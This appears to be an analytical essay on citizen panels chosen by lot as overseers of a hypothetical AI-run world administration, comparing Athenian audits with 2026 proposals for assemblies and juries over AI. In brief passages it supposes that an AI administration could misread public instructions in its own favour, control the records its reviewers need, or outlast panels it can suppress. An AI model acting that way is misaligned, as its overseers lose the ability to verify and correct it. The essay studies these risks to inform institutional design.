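# Randomly selected citizen panels as overseers of an AI-run world administration

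## What a citizen panel over an automated world administration would be

Citizen oversight of an automated world administration is a hypothetical form of government. AI systems would do the executive work of a single worldwide authority, and ordinary people chosen by lot would judge whether the systems did it properly. The panels' procedures come from the jury courts of ancient Athens and the citizens' assemblies that governments have convened since the 1980s. The idea of a single worldwide authority comes from philosophers who think that one decision-maker may some day stand above all states.

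Suppose a new disease is spreading and the world's factories can make two billion doses of vaccine in the first six months, for more than eight billion people. The administration's AI systems decide which regions get doses and when, and they direct the ships and clinics that deliver them. One region waits eleven weeks longer than its neighbours. Residents complain that the delay broke the administration's standing rule to send vaccine where it will save the most lives. The administration answers that earlier doses would have spoiled because the region lacked cold storage, and it relies on storage records that it keeps itself. A panel of five hundred people, drawn by lot from all over the world, hears both accounts and must judge whether the administration acted properly, though few of its members have ever seen an epidemiological model.

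### Lotteries and panels

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery instead of by election or appointment. A panel is any body of ordinary people chosen this way, whatever its size or length of service. The term covers both an Athenian court that sat for a day and a modern assembly that meets over several months.

Most current advocates of sortition favour it because a body drawn by lot resembles the population it comes from. The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues that lotteries historically served a different purpose. Athens, the Italian republics of the late Middle Ages and the English jury courts used them to keep powerful people from choosing the officials who would govern or judge them. Bagg calls this danger capture, meaning that a public body is steered toward a private or partial interest, which can include the interest of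 the body it oversees. Election and appointment both leave room for capture, since anyone who can sway the voters or the appointing minister can influence who gets the post. A lottery ignores all reasons for preferring one person to another, both corrupt and sound.

For the vaccine case this second purpose matters more. Five hundred people cannot mirror humanity in much detail, and Bagg says full representation typically needs a sample in the thousands, which is too many for a real discussion. But an honest draw of five hundred, or even fifty, ensures that the administration has not selected its own judges. Bagg would therefore have panels review particular decisions and leave legislation to others. The five hundred in the vaccine case are a panel of this kind, called an oversight jury, which meets for a short time to give a verdict on one defined question about the conduct of officials or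 institutions. In Bagg's version, the jury sits for a few weeks at most and hears an advocate for each side.

### How far AI ran governments in 2026

An automated administration is a government executive in which AI systems, not human officials, prepare and carry out most decisions. No government in 2026 fitted that description. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reported that nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted AI in some form by September. Newer systems were starting to pursue goals on a government's behalf instead of just answering questions. American states were using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), in the trade publication PYMNTS. The United Arab Emirates had the boldest plan.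 In April it committed to moving half of its government sectors and services within two years to AI capable of "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Humans stayed in charge of the change, with the teams carrying it out answering to ministers and heads of agencies (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*), and 80,000 federal employees were to learn the new tools. The 50 per cent was still a target in late November, when 17 outside partners joined the project (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). Schneier and Sanders had written a year earlier, in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), that officials already governed with AI but that full government by AI was not close.

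### Why a world authority needs checks inside it

A world authority is a single decision-maker at the highest level, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that a good one could stop arms races and other contests that no single participant can end.

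When a single state adopts ruinous policies today, the rest of the world limits the damage. Competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people emigrate, and better technology arrives from abroad. Would-be reformers can point to a country that does things better. Bostrom observes that none of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton, and adds that one with good enough surveillance might last forever. Under the present order, the government of the region that waited eleven weeks could look for another supplier or ask a rival power for doses, and scientists in other countries could publish their own count of the deaths. Under a world authority there would be no independent countries to do these things, so any correction would have to come from inside the same political system.

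Bostrom allows that a singleton may contain many independent agents and that its inhabitants may decide its goals. A world authority could therefore consist of an AI administration and citizen panels that can overrule it, with the administration as one part of the authority. But if the administration alone holds Bostrom's first power, the ability to put down any internal threat, the panels sit only for as long as it lets them, even though the written rules of the two designs could be identical.

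### The Athenian courts and the audit

Athens in the fourth century BCE is the most thorough precedent for building such checks into a government. The main source is the *Athenian Constitution*, an account of the city's institutions traditionally attributed to Aristotle. At its peak the city had about 30,000 full male citizens in a population of about 250,000, according to Melissa Lane's *Plato and the Idea of Political Office* (2023). Women, resident foreigners and slaves had no vote. The Athenians chose about 600 of their roughly 700 executive officials by lot and elected the rest, including all the military commanders and some of the highest financial officers.

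Each year's jury pool had 6,000 citizens over thirty, or one in five citizens by Lane's figure for the citizen body. The courts sat on 150 to 200 days a year, and pool members who wanted to serve on a given day turned up for the draw. Private suits worth up to 1,000 drachmas went to 201 jurors, and larger ones to 401. Most courts had 500 members (501 on the usual modern count), and the city combined two or three courts for the gravest public cases.

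Each side spoke for a fixed time, which an attendant measured with a water-clock, and no trial lasted more than a day. In *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, Bers and Lanni (2003) stress how few constraints the jurors faced. No judge explained the law to them or stopped a speaker who wandered from the point. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, and nobody could appeal it. They did not retire to discuss the case, but they heckled freely, and Bers and Lanni suggest that the shouting may have helped them share what they knew of the law and the witnesses. Each juror then took two brass ballots, one with a pierced stem for the accuser and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He covered the stem of the ballot he chose with his hand and dropped it into a bronze urn. A tie went to the defendant.

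Officials faced these courts mainly at the end of each term, usually a year, when they had to pass an audit. Ten auditors, themselves drawn by lot, checked the accounts and brought them before a jury. Anyone the jury convicted of embezzlement or bribery repaid ten times the sum. A second stage was open to any accuser. The citizen body was divided into ten tribes, and an examiner for each sat opposite the statue of the tribe's hero during market hours. For three days after an official passed the financial audit, people could hand the examiner a whitened tablet giving their own name, the official's name, the alleged offence and a proposed penalty. If the examiner found the charge convincing, he sent public cases to the magistrates who ran the courts, and they brought them before a jury, whose decision was final.

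Lane notes that the official could not legally travel or transfer property until the process was over. Penalties ranged from fines to exile and death. Citizens could also act before the year ended. Ten times a year the Assembly, which was open to all citizens, voted on whether officials were doing their work properly, and a private person could report an official to the Council at any time for disobeying the law.

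Elster (2012), in *Accountability in Athenian Politics*, judges Athenian democracy a great success and credits its checks on rash decisions by citizens and abuse of power by leaders. But the record has ugly episodes. After the sea battle of Arginusae, the Assembly, not a jury, condemned ten generals in a single vote, although, by Aristotle's account, some had taken no part in the fighting and others had needed rescue themselves. The right to accuse also produced professional accusers, and the Assembly set aside time once a year to hear complaints against them. Jurors themselves could not be made to explain a vote or be punished for it, an asymmetry that Matthew Landauer, in *Dangerous Counsel*, calls "the central fact" of Athenian accountability.

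### What the Athenian courts depended on

Athenian jurors understood the work they were judging. Athens never developed a technical legal language, so litigants told their stories in everyday words, and trials near the shopping district drew crowds as popular entertainment. Much of what officials did was also familiar. Market commissioners checked that goods were pure, others inspected weights and measures, and a board of five maintained the roads. Because nobody could hold most civil offices more than once, many people served, and a good share of any jury must have held an office or known somebody who had. Officials did have expert help, some of it from public slaves, as Lane points out in *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond* (2019). Still, no Athenian jury faced anything like the capability gap in the vaccine case, which is the difference in knowledge and reasoning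 ability between the AI administration and its overseers.

The city could also punish its officials. The classicist Athanasios Efstathiou describes the audit as meant to discourage office-holders from amassing political power. It could do so because they had property, citizenship and a life to lose. An AI system has none of these in the ordinary sense. A panel might order engineers to correct or replace it, and might punish humans who had tampered with it. Both remedies would come after the fact, and it is unclear what would deter the system beforehand, as fear of the tenfold fine could deter a treasurer.

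Finally, the courts were large and nobody knew in advance who would sit in them. Aristotle held that small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones, whether with money or influence. Size alone had not prevented bribery. He names Anytus, whom the Athenians prosecuted over the loss of Pylos in the fifth century, as the first man to bribe a jury. To judge from Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, jurors at that time secured a seat simply by arriving early. In the fourth century, Athens replaced this with a draw that Aristotle takes several chapters to describe. Each juror brought a ticket bearing his name. An official drew black and white dice, with one white die for every five jurors required, to decide whose tickets were chosen. Each man selected then drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court, and received a staff in that court's colour so that he could not slip into another. Further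 lots decided which magistrate presided over each court, who ran the water-clock and who counted the votes. All this happened on the day of the trial, so a litigant had no time to find out which jurors to bribe.

A world panel could easily copy the size. The same-day draw would be harder to copy, because the five hundred panelists in the vaccine case would need at least a few days to learn how cold storage relates to the complaint, and each extra day would give someone another chance to influence them.

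### The modern citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies accept that risk in order to have better-informed members. A citizens' assembly is a panel, usually of 40 to 300 people, that hears evidence, deliberates over several sessions and makes recommendations. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from the non-profit institute DemocracyNext, describes the usual steps. Organisers draw the members by lottery so that the group broadly represents the community. The members then learn about the issue, typically from written briefings and from specialists and interested parties who appear before them. They deliberate with the help of facilitators, whose job is to keep the discussion fair and moving. At the end they look for common ground and write recommendations to the body that convened them. The guide cites an OECD database that lists 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects including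 abortion, same-sex marriage, city planning and climate policy.

DemocracyNext traces the citizens' assembly back to Athens, but an assembly resembles an Athenian court only in choosing its members by lottery. The court heard two opponents and voted without formal discussion, and its verdict bound everybody. An assembly hears material that its organisers have arranged, discusses it at length and then gives advice. It is therefore well suited to considering what an administration should aim at, such as whether scarce vaccine should go first to the old or to the people with the most years of life to lose. Whether the administration kept to its aim is a question for a court. The five hundred citizens must answer that second question, but they need almost as much preparation as an assembly, so a good deal depends on who prepares them.

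## The proposals for AI and the powers they give to panels

No published design seems to put citizen panels over a world government run by AI. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that few people have set out a clear picture of a more democratic way to govern even today's AI. The nearest proposals, most of them from 2026, would give panels some power over AI systems or the companies that build them, while human governments stay in place. Each covers part of what the vaccine case requires.

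An older paper, *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020), describes a state in which algorithms draw a small parliament by lot, but the parliament does not oversee the algorithms. In its example, 50,000 people in a population of a million want a dictatorship, and the parliament has 22 seats. The chance that they get 11 seats or more is about two in a billion, so it would take millions of years to lose the democracy through bad luck. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes an honest draw. If the parliament's job were to check the algorithms, an algorithm that ran the lottery could choose its own overseers, which an honest draw is supposed to prevent.

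### Setting rules for AI companies

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* makes the most ambitious of the proposals, a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA. One Project was co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, who also co-founded the software company Asana. It argues that a company that slows down to make its systems safer loses ground to one that does not, so only rules that apply to every company can change what they all do. One Project thinks the public should make those rules, mainly through citizens' assemblies with real authority to set goals and limits. The members would decide which risks are unacceptable, which safeguards companies must have, what companies must disclose to the public, and how to share the wealth that AI produces.

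A technical body of experts would turn these decisions into enforceable standards. One Project models GAIA on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own governing bodies but is tied to treaties between states. GAIA would have rules meant to stop any one powerful country from blocking it. Below it, assemblies in cities and states would handle local matters, such as whether a town accepts a data centre, and pass their views upward. One Project does not say how many members the global assemblies would have or how long they would serve, though it says an assembly can produce a policy in weeks.

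Existing governments would do most of the enforcement. A few democratic states control the supply chain for advanced chips and could withhold chips from companies that broke the rules, so One Project thinks GAIA could start without China. Regulators, courts and tax authorities would add pressure. The public would also hold governing shares in the largest AI companies, because One Project believes that outside rules alone tend to weaken over time. It cites American broadcasting, where Congress declared the airwaves public property and industry lobbying then greatly weakened the obligations that came with a licence.

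In the vaccine case, an assembly of this kind could write the rule that doses go where they will save the most lives, and the technical body could specify how to count those lives. The residents who waited eleven weeks would have a harder time challenging the delay. One Project makes the technical body accountable to the assemblies but describes no hearing at which anybody could challenge its work, and no way to remove its staff. It also says that the assembly would not approve individual classified operations, just as Congress does not approve individual military missions. This sensibly keeps a few hundred amateurs out of daily management, but the dispute in the vaccine case was about the delay, which is a matter of daily management, and not about the rule.

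GAIA's means of enforcement would also work poorly under a world authority because they depend on many independent powers, including chip-exporting states, national courts and cities such as Amsterdam, which imposed a moratorium on data centres in 2022. Under a single government, all of these would be part of the organisation that the panel is trying to check.

One Project leaves open how its assemblies would divide so much work. In a short essay, *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne suggests running several juries in parallel. He was responding to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who fear that once AI can replace human labour, the powerful will lose their reason to invest in people, much as rulers with oil money can ignore their citizens. Vergne agrees with their call for stronger democratic institutions but thinks elections and legislatures are too slow, because parliaments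 take years to process what AI companies release in weeks.

In Vergne's scheme, one jury would review safety, another the economic transition, a third rights and justice, and a fourth the global commons (the things all of humanity shares). A meta-jury would settle conflicts between them. It might be needed if, for example, the safety jury wanted to shut down the system that routes vaccines until engineers had found a fault, while the rights jury wanted to keep it running because people would die during the shutdown. Each jury could be right about its own subject. A single panel would avoid such conflicts, but it would be overworked.

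Vergne would let the members use AI assistants to explain expert evidence, look for counter-arguments and run simulations. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Outsiders could then see why the members had decided as they did, whereas Athenian jurors left no record of their reasons. But if the ledger showed how each member had voted, a briber could check that the members he paid had voted as agreed, which the covered ballots in Athens made difficult.

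The essay gives no numbers, terms of service or means of enforcement, and its claim about speed is only partly convincing. Vergne's main example is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members met for seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 legal proposals. This was fast for a national debate on climate policy but slow compared with an industry that, on Vergne's own description, moves in weeks. A standing jury that can reconvene at short notice would save organisers time on recruitment, but new members would still have to learn the subject.

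### Writing a constitution for AI

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a panel called the People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). AI developers write documents, often called constitutions, that set out the values and rules a model should follow, and use them in training. The council would decide which of these documents are acceptable for models that the United States government buys.

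The Council would be a representative group of 100 people from across the country, who would serve for two years. Before their term began, they would spend three months learning the basics of AI and then the current thinking about model constitutions. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would probably help vet them. The members would choose three constitutions, without writing any themselves, from a pool of drafts by AI companies, research organisations and any members of the public who had collected 100,000 electronic signatures.

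The three constitutions would stay in force for two years, during which CAISI would evaluate how models trained on each one performed. CAISI could call the Council together and suggest amendments if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. The next Council could keep the existing texts, amend them or choose new ones.

No law would oblige a company to use any of the three, but a company that refused could not get federal contracts that required one. Frazier expects few companies to give up so much business, and thinks large private customers would eventually want the same standard. He prefers a lottery to the alternatives partly because of what happened at Meta. The company once let Facebook users vote on some of its policies, but too few took part. Its later Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, consists largely of lawyers, former policymakers and civil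 society leaders, and Frazier thinks it has no direct connection to users. He also rejects Congress, because so many Americans distrust it that much of the public would dispute whatever it chose.

Frazier's proposal is more precise than One Project's or Vergne's about who would serve on a panel and for how long. In one respect it is also closer to an automated administration, because the models it covers would do some of the government's own work. A constitution can shape millions of decisions that no panel will see. It is written in ordinary language, so a juror with no training in computer science can at least read it.

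The Council would have limited power. The pool would include the companies' own drafts, and a company would need to adopt only one of the three winners, so a company whose existing document was picked would not have to change anything. The plan also relies on training to make a model follow its constitution. Frazier considers these documents very effective, but he concedes that the companies' experts would stop far short of claiming to have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The proposal gives the Council no inspectors of its own, and the Council would hear about any failure from CAISI.

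The threat of losing a contract works because a government can buy from someone else. A world administration that already ran on one company's system might have no other supplier ready. To give its panels this leverage, it would have to keep several systems in working order, which would be expensive.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants people all over the world to help write the text as well as choose it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for governing AI by lottery. With more time, she would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one. By August 2026 she feared that there might not be time for this, and her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a three-tier process that would begin with a much faster step.

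Landemore's process would start with the chatbots that people already use. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. ChatGPT and its competitors would ask their users what AI should do for them and what it should never do, and the models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. The draft could show where regions disagree. For instance, Western respondents might stress individual privacy, while African and Indian respondents might stress economic development and control over their own data. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. Next, local and national citizens' assemblies would consider the main issues, ideally alongside referendums, and send their results to a global citizens' assembly convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft. If events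 moved too fast for the assemblies to finish, the earlier draft would still exist.

Only the assemblies would certainly use a lottery. People who answer a chatbot's questions choose to take part, and anyone without internet access is left out. Landemore accepts that this limits the draft's legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the documents. But those corrections took generations, and she wants to start with chatbots because there may be only a few years left.

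Landemore also raises a problem with the models that would do the summarising. The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models were often more extreme than the average respondent. Some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. They also tended to compress the world's moral differences. Landemore proposes having several models debate the draft, so that there is a record of their disagreements, and letting people revise the result. She admits that a few companies would still control all the models. The problem would be worse in an automated administration, because the same system would summarise the public's instructions and have to obey them. It could misread them in its own favour, and nobody would know unless people had kept their own record of what they asked for.

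Landemore thinks earlier consultations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta show that the technique works, and that it lacks only commitment from those companies and from governments. She compares the force of the finished constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the constitution, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and states or companies that ignored it would damage their reputations. They might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for buying chips. She acknowledges that many signatories of the Universal Declaration violate it every day. Even this mild pressure would be weaker against a world authority, because there would be no other governments to think less of it or deny it such benefits.

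### Watching a slowdown

A month later Landemore published a different plan with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) explains why agreement among chief executives would not be enough. The companies are racing one another inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by arguing that "if we slow down, China wins", so the race between countries is the companies' best excuse for continuing their own.

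Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, only if every one of them stays at his post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the hare, so he goes after it only when he stops trusting the others to stay. The stag stands for development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country could gain by racing ahead.

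In an invented example, two companies each gain 4 if both slow down. A company that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. If each is certain that the other will slow down, neither has a reason to race, because 4 is more than 3. If a company thinks its rival will slow down only with probability *p*, it expects to gain 4*p* by slowing down, so it will race unless *p* is above three-quarters. Larger groups need more trust. With five companies, one that is 90 per cent sure of each of the other four will think there is a 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, chance that all four slow down (if it treats their choices as independent). That is below three-quarters, so it will race, even though it would prefer that all five slow down.

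In such a case, the companies need assurance, which Landemore and Tang say takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Verification has begun, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the danger levels they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. A lottery suits this task well because neither the US nor the Chinese government would pick the members, although the members would still return to countries with a stake in the answer. The assembly would increase trust in the evaluators' findings but could not make them more accurate.

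The plan fails if the race is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. This happens if a company that races while its rival holds back gains 5 instead of 3, because proof that the rival has slowed down then gives the company a reason to race. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader, so a shared slowdown is worth more. Whether a government agrees will depend on how likely it thinks ruin is and how much it values a lead. A government that values a lead at twice a safe, shared slowdown, and ruin at zero, will prefer the slowdown only if it thinks racing is more likely than not to end in ruin. If it values the lead at only a tenth more than the slowdown, a one-in-ten chance of ruin is enough. The stag hunt therefore fairly describes a race between governments that see little lasting advantage in winning, but it is less clear that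 the US and Chinese governments see it that way.

Landemore and Tang say that slowing AI down does not require placing it under "a single world power", so their plan is an alternative to a world authority. If a trusted witness could end an arms race among independent states, one of Bostrom's arguments for a singleton would be much weaker, and the region waiting for vaccine would keep its other suppliers and its foreign scientists. But if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to be able to punish cheating, which again supports Bostrom's argument.

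A witness could still be useful once a world authority existed, but there would be no rival powers to reassure. Its audience would be the authority's own residents, who need to know whether the administration is keeping its word. For example, residents who have been told that their region lacked cold storage cannot see the records themselves.

### A place at the United Nations

All of these schemes would need new institutions or new commitments from powerful companies. A more modest plan would link citizens to talks that governments already hold. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all 193 member states have a seat. As its first meeting opened on 6 July 2026, Davies, Field Reid, Oman and colleagues (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, called for permanent links between the forum and public deliberation around the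 world. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had already put forward a transnational assembly chosen by lot as one of five options for public involvement, and Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had presented such an assembly as a counterweight to competition between nations.

The citizens' track would connect the UN forum with community assemblies through "docking points", places in the official process where delegates would have to hear and consider the public's conclusions. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives examples. A transnational assembly could contribute to the agenda before each meeting and have a slot on the main programme, alongside the UN's scientific panel. A standing secretariat or similar mechanism would track what became of the public's contributions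 and report back to the contributors. Davies's model is a recent climate assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. The supporting evidence includes a casebook of over 80 public processes on AI, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

Davies also wants affected communities to take part in any audit of whether governments have kept their commitments on AI. Few of the other plans come so close to the Athenian audit. But in Athens a complaint could lead to punishment, while under the citizens' track it would go into a discussion among governments, which could ignore it.

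The plan is still at an early stage. By September 2026 the campaign behind it, Citizens' Track on AI, was designing a toolkit for community assemblies and had published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. New co-chairs were preparing that meeting in November, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

DemocracyNext objects to every global assembly because no public authority at that level can enforce the assembly's decisions. It instead recommends local and regional assemblies, and others on European Union policy, where governments can act on the results. The objection is strong against the citizens' track and Landemore's constitution. GAIA partly answers it by using the powers of national governments. A world authority would be able to enforce a panel's decisions, but it would also be the body under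 review. A panel that ruled against the authority would be in a weaker position if it had to rely on the authority to carry out the verdict than if it could turn to an independent state.

### How the proposals compare

GAIA is the only one of the six proposals that would be global, binding and permanent, and its rules would apply mainly to companies. Frazier's council has the most direct influence on how AI systems behave, but it covers only one country. Most of the plans ask panels to say what AI should do. Bagg would instead have juries judge particular decisions after the fact, but he had human officials in mind, as did other writers who would let panels review or dismiss executives.

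| Proposal | Global? | Binding? | Permanent? | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Assembly (One Project) | Yes, though it could start without China | Yes, through governments that enforce its standards | Yes | Mainly companies |
| People's AI Constitution Council (Frazier) | No, United States only | Only on companies that want certain federal contracts | Yes, with new members every two years | AI systems, through their developers |
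| Parallel juries and a meta-jury (Vergne) | Partly; one jury covers the global commons | Not specified | Yes | AI systems and their effects on society |
| Three-tier deliberation (Landemore) | Yes | No; pressure through reputation and access to research and chips | No, a single process lasting several years | AI systems, companies and states |
| Assembly as witness to a slowdown (Landemore and Tang) | Yes | Relies on assurance instead of coercion | Would have to last as long as the slowdown | Companies and the governments behind them |
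| Citizens' track at the UN (Davies and colleagues) | Yes | No, advisory | Yes | Governments negotiating about AI |

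## Setting goals, reviewing conduct and dismissing the administrator

Most of the proposals for AI would have panels set the systems' goals, which would be only part of the work in an automated administration. When systems failed, engineers would have to find out why. If a failure was doing harm, somebody would have to choose a response before anyone fully understood the cause. Later, somebody would have to judge whether the administration had behaved properly and should keep its position.

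### Which tasks suit a panel

A panel might take on four tasks: stating the values an administration must serve and the risks it may take, diagnosing a technical failure, choosing the response to an emergency, and reviewing conduct afterwards. A natural division gives panels the values and the review, and leaves diagnosis and emergencies to specialists. Expert knowledge can't settle who should get scarce vaccine first, and an assembly can take months to decide. France's climate convention did similar work when it turned a national emissions target into proposals and considered who should bear the cost. Diagnosis is urgent and specialised, and telling five hundred people about a flaw in the system that routes vaccine might teach somebody how to exploit it. An emergency may allow only hours for a decision, but a panel could still have some control by setting limits in advance, such as allowing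 the administration to divert up to a tenth of a region's doses for two weeks.

Reviewing the vaccine case includes diagnosing what went wrong, because the panel has to know whether the region really lacked cold storage. A panel cannot search a database for a fault, and if the administration's own engineers answer the question, the review can only confirm what they report. The panel could instead hear two teams of engineers who disagree and decide which explanation the evidence supports, much as civil juries do in medical negligence cases. Bagg thinks the common claim that jurors cannot assess expert testimony is overstated.

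Limits set in advance are also a weak control over emergencies, because the worst emergencies are usually unforeseen. A limit loose enough to allow for every disaster would restrain very little. An on-call panel could be a stronger control if every emergency order lapsed after, say, fourteen days unless the panel renewed it. Its members would only have to decide whether the existing response should continue, not design one themselves.

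Reviewing a decision afterwards comes too late if the harm is irreversible. A verdict cannot help a resident who died in the ninth week of the delay. A panel would therefore have to approve irreversible decisions before the administrator carries them out.

Even stating values is less safe than it looks, because an open question like "What should the administration aim at?" has no fixed list of answers, and whoever draws up the options has great influence over the result. So the four tasks do not divide neatly into two that suit panels and two that do not. How open the question is seems to matter more, and two of the best-known advocates of sortition disagree on this point.

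### Legislatures drawn by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, would give panels the most open task, making law. He argues that elections hold politicians to account only if voters know what their representatives are doing, understand the issue, and can tell whether the result is good for themselves and for everyone else. He calls not knowing what representatives are doing "conduct ignorance": "if I don't know what you've done, I can't hold you accountable for it." Where voters are ignorant in these ways, he expects the powerful to capture elected officials.

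His remedy is to replace the United States Congress with thirty legislatures, each covering one area, such as health, energy or immigration. Each would have 300 members drawn by lot, who would serve for three years, with 100 replaced every year. Nobody would have to serve, but the pay might be around $500,000 a year. Members would lose the pay if they had forbidden contact with interested parties or took favours from them, even after leaving.

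Each legislature would hold two sessions a year. Members would choose an agenda from proposals by the public and by people already involved in the issue, then hear experts, activists and others with a stake in it. They would consult people at home, debate, publish drafts for comment, and then vote. The result would become law directly or, in some versions, with the agreement of the executive or another legislature. The legislatures and the courts would share oversight of the agencies that carry out the law.

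In his later book, Guerrero changed the numbers to twenty legislatures of 450 members, still 9,000 in total, according to *Lottocracy*, a critical review in Boston Review. The review questions whether three-year terms are long enough. It points out that 54 per cent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, yet Guerrero wants members to evaluate expert testimony on very complex subjects independently. Members take whatever they learn with them when their terms end.

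In the vaccine case, a health legislature could write the rule about saving the most lives and amend it when the results were bad. Its members would have time to learn some epidemiology, so they would be less ignorant of the issue. They would still be ignorant of the administrator's conduct, because they could not learn from epidemiology what one region's cold stores contained last March. The residents, by contrast, know the delay was bad for them but cannot tell whether it was bad overall.

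### Bagg's argument for narrow verdicts

Bagg thinks legislatures of this kind would increase the manipulation they are supposed to prevent. He thinks most ordinary people can handle complex political questions in the right setting, but he worries about how much preparation lawmaking requires. Legislation can cover any subject, and money spent on one problem is unavailable for another, so nobody can judge a law well without understanding many others. Even very gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on all this.

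Bagg sees a danger in the staff who provide the training. They choose the readings, invite the experts and frame the options, so they can influence what members come to believe, and every powerful interest would try to capture them. Long service would also change the members, who would make political friends, form factions and begin to think about their next job. Shorter terms would reduce these temptations, but members with less time to learn would rely on the staff even more. A legislature drawn by lot therefore cannot satisfy both the Boston Review's concern about lost expertise, which favors longer terms, and Bagg's concern about careers, which favors shorter ones.

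Bagg thinks dividing the work by subject does not solve the idea's problems, because much of politics concerns priorities between subjects. If thirty legislatures each make reasonable demands on the same budget, somebody must decide which demands to meet, and he expects the staff to do it out of public view. Guerrero accepts that coherence and budgeting are real difficulties but thinks better design could solve them. Under an automated administration, the health legislature might order vaccines shipped first while the food legislature ordered grain shipped first. The AI systems that schedule the ships would have to reconcile the two orders, and would be making policy when they did.

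Bagg's alternative is the oversight jury. Its members take the law as given and decide only whether officials broke it in a particular case, by a standard fixed in advance. They can learn enough to do this in days, from two opposing advocates whose bias is obvious instead of from staff who are supposed to be neutral. Jurors don't set their own agenda either, since a jury sits when somebody makes an accusation, or automatically when a decision is large enough. Bagg adds that it is easier to recognise a violation of the public interest than to define the public interest. People who disagree about the best way to auction broadcasting licences can still agree that nobody should bribe the auctioneer.

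The argument is strong, but its last step assumes that a narrow question is an easy one. "Did the delay break the rule to save the most lives?" is narrow, yet answering it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the delay. Suppose that 100,000 doses would prevent 400 deaths in the region that waited if none of them spoiled, and 300 in the neighbouring region, where cold storage is good. If a share *s* of the doses spoiled in the waiting region, they would prevent only 400(1 − *s*) deaths there, which is more than 300 whenever *s* is below a quarter. So the administration broke the rule if less than a quarter of the doses would have spoiled, and kept it if more would have. Two competent advocates could explain this to a jury in an afternoon, but the jury would then need a reliable estimate of *s*, and the administration keeps the records from which that estimate would come.

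The burden of proof therefore matters. Bagg would let it vary, from proof beyond reasonable doubt in cases about defence contracts to mere evidence of harm in cases about mergers. If the residents had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that fewer than a quarter of the doses would have spoiled, they would lose whenever the records were missing. Missing records would instead count against the administration if it had to justify the delay, giving it a reason to keep good ones.

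Bagg's standard also needs some adjustment, because his jurors ask whether officials favoured a private party or faction at the public's expense. An AI administration might delay the doses because of a faulty forecast, without favouring anyone, and a jury looking only for capture would have to clear it. The residents need a jury that asks whether the administration broke its rule, whatever the cause.

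Bagg takes most seriously the worry that another body with a veto would obstruct reform and protect the status quo. A jury that could suspend vaccine deliveries while it deliberated might do more harm than the delay it was investigating. It could avoid this by ruling on past conduct and letting current deliveries continue unless both sides agreed to stop them.

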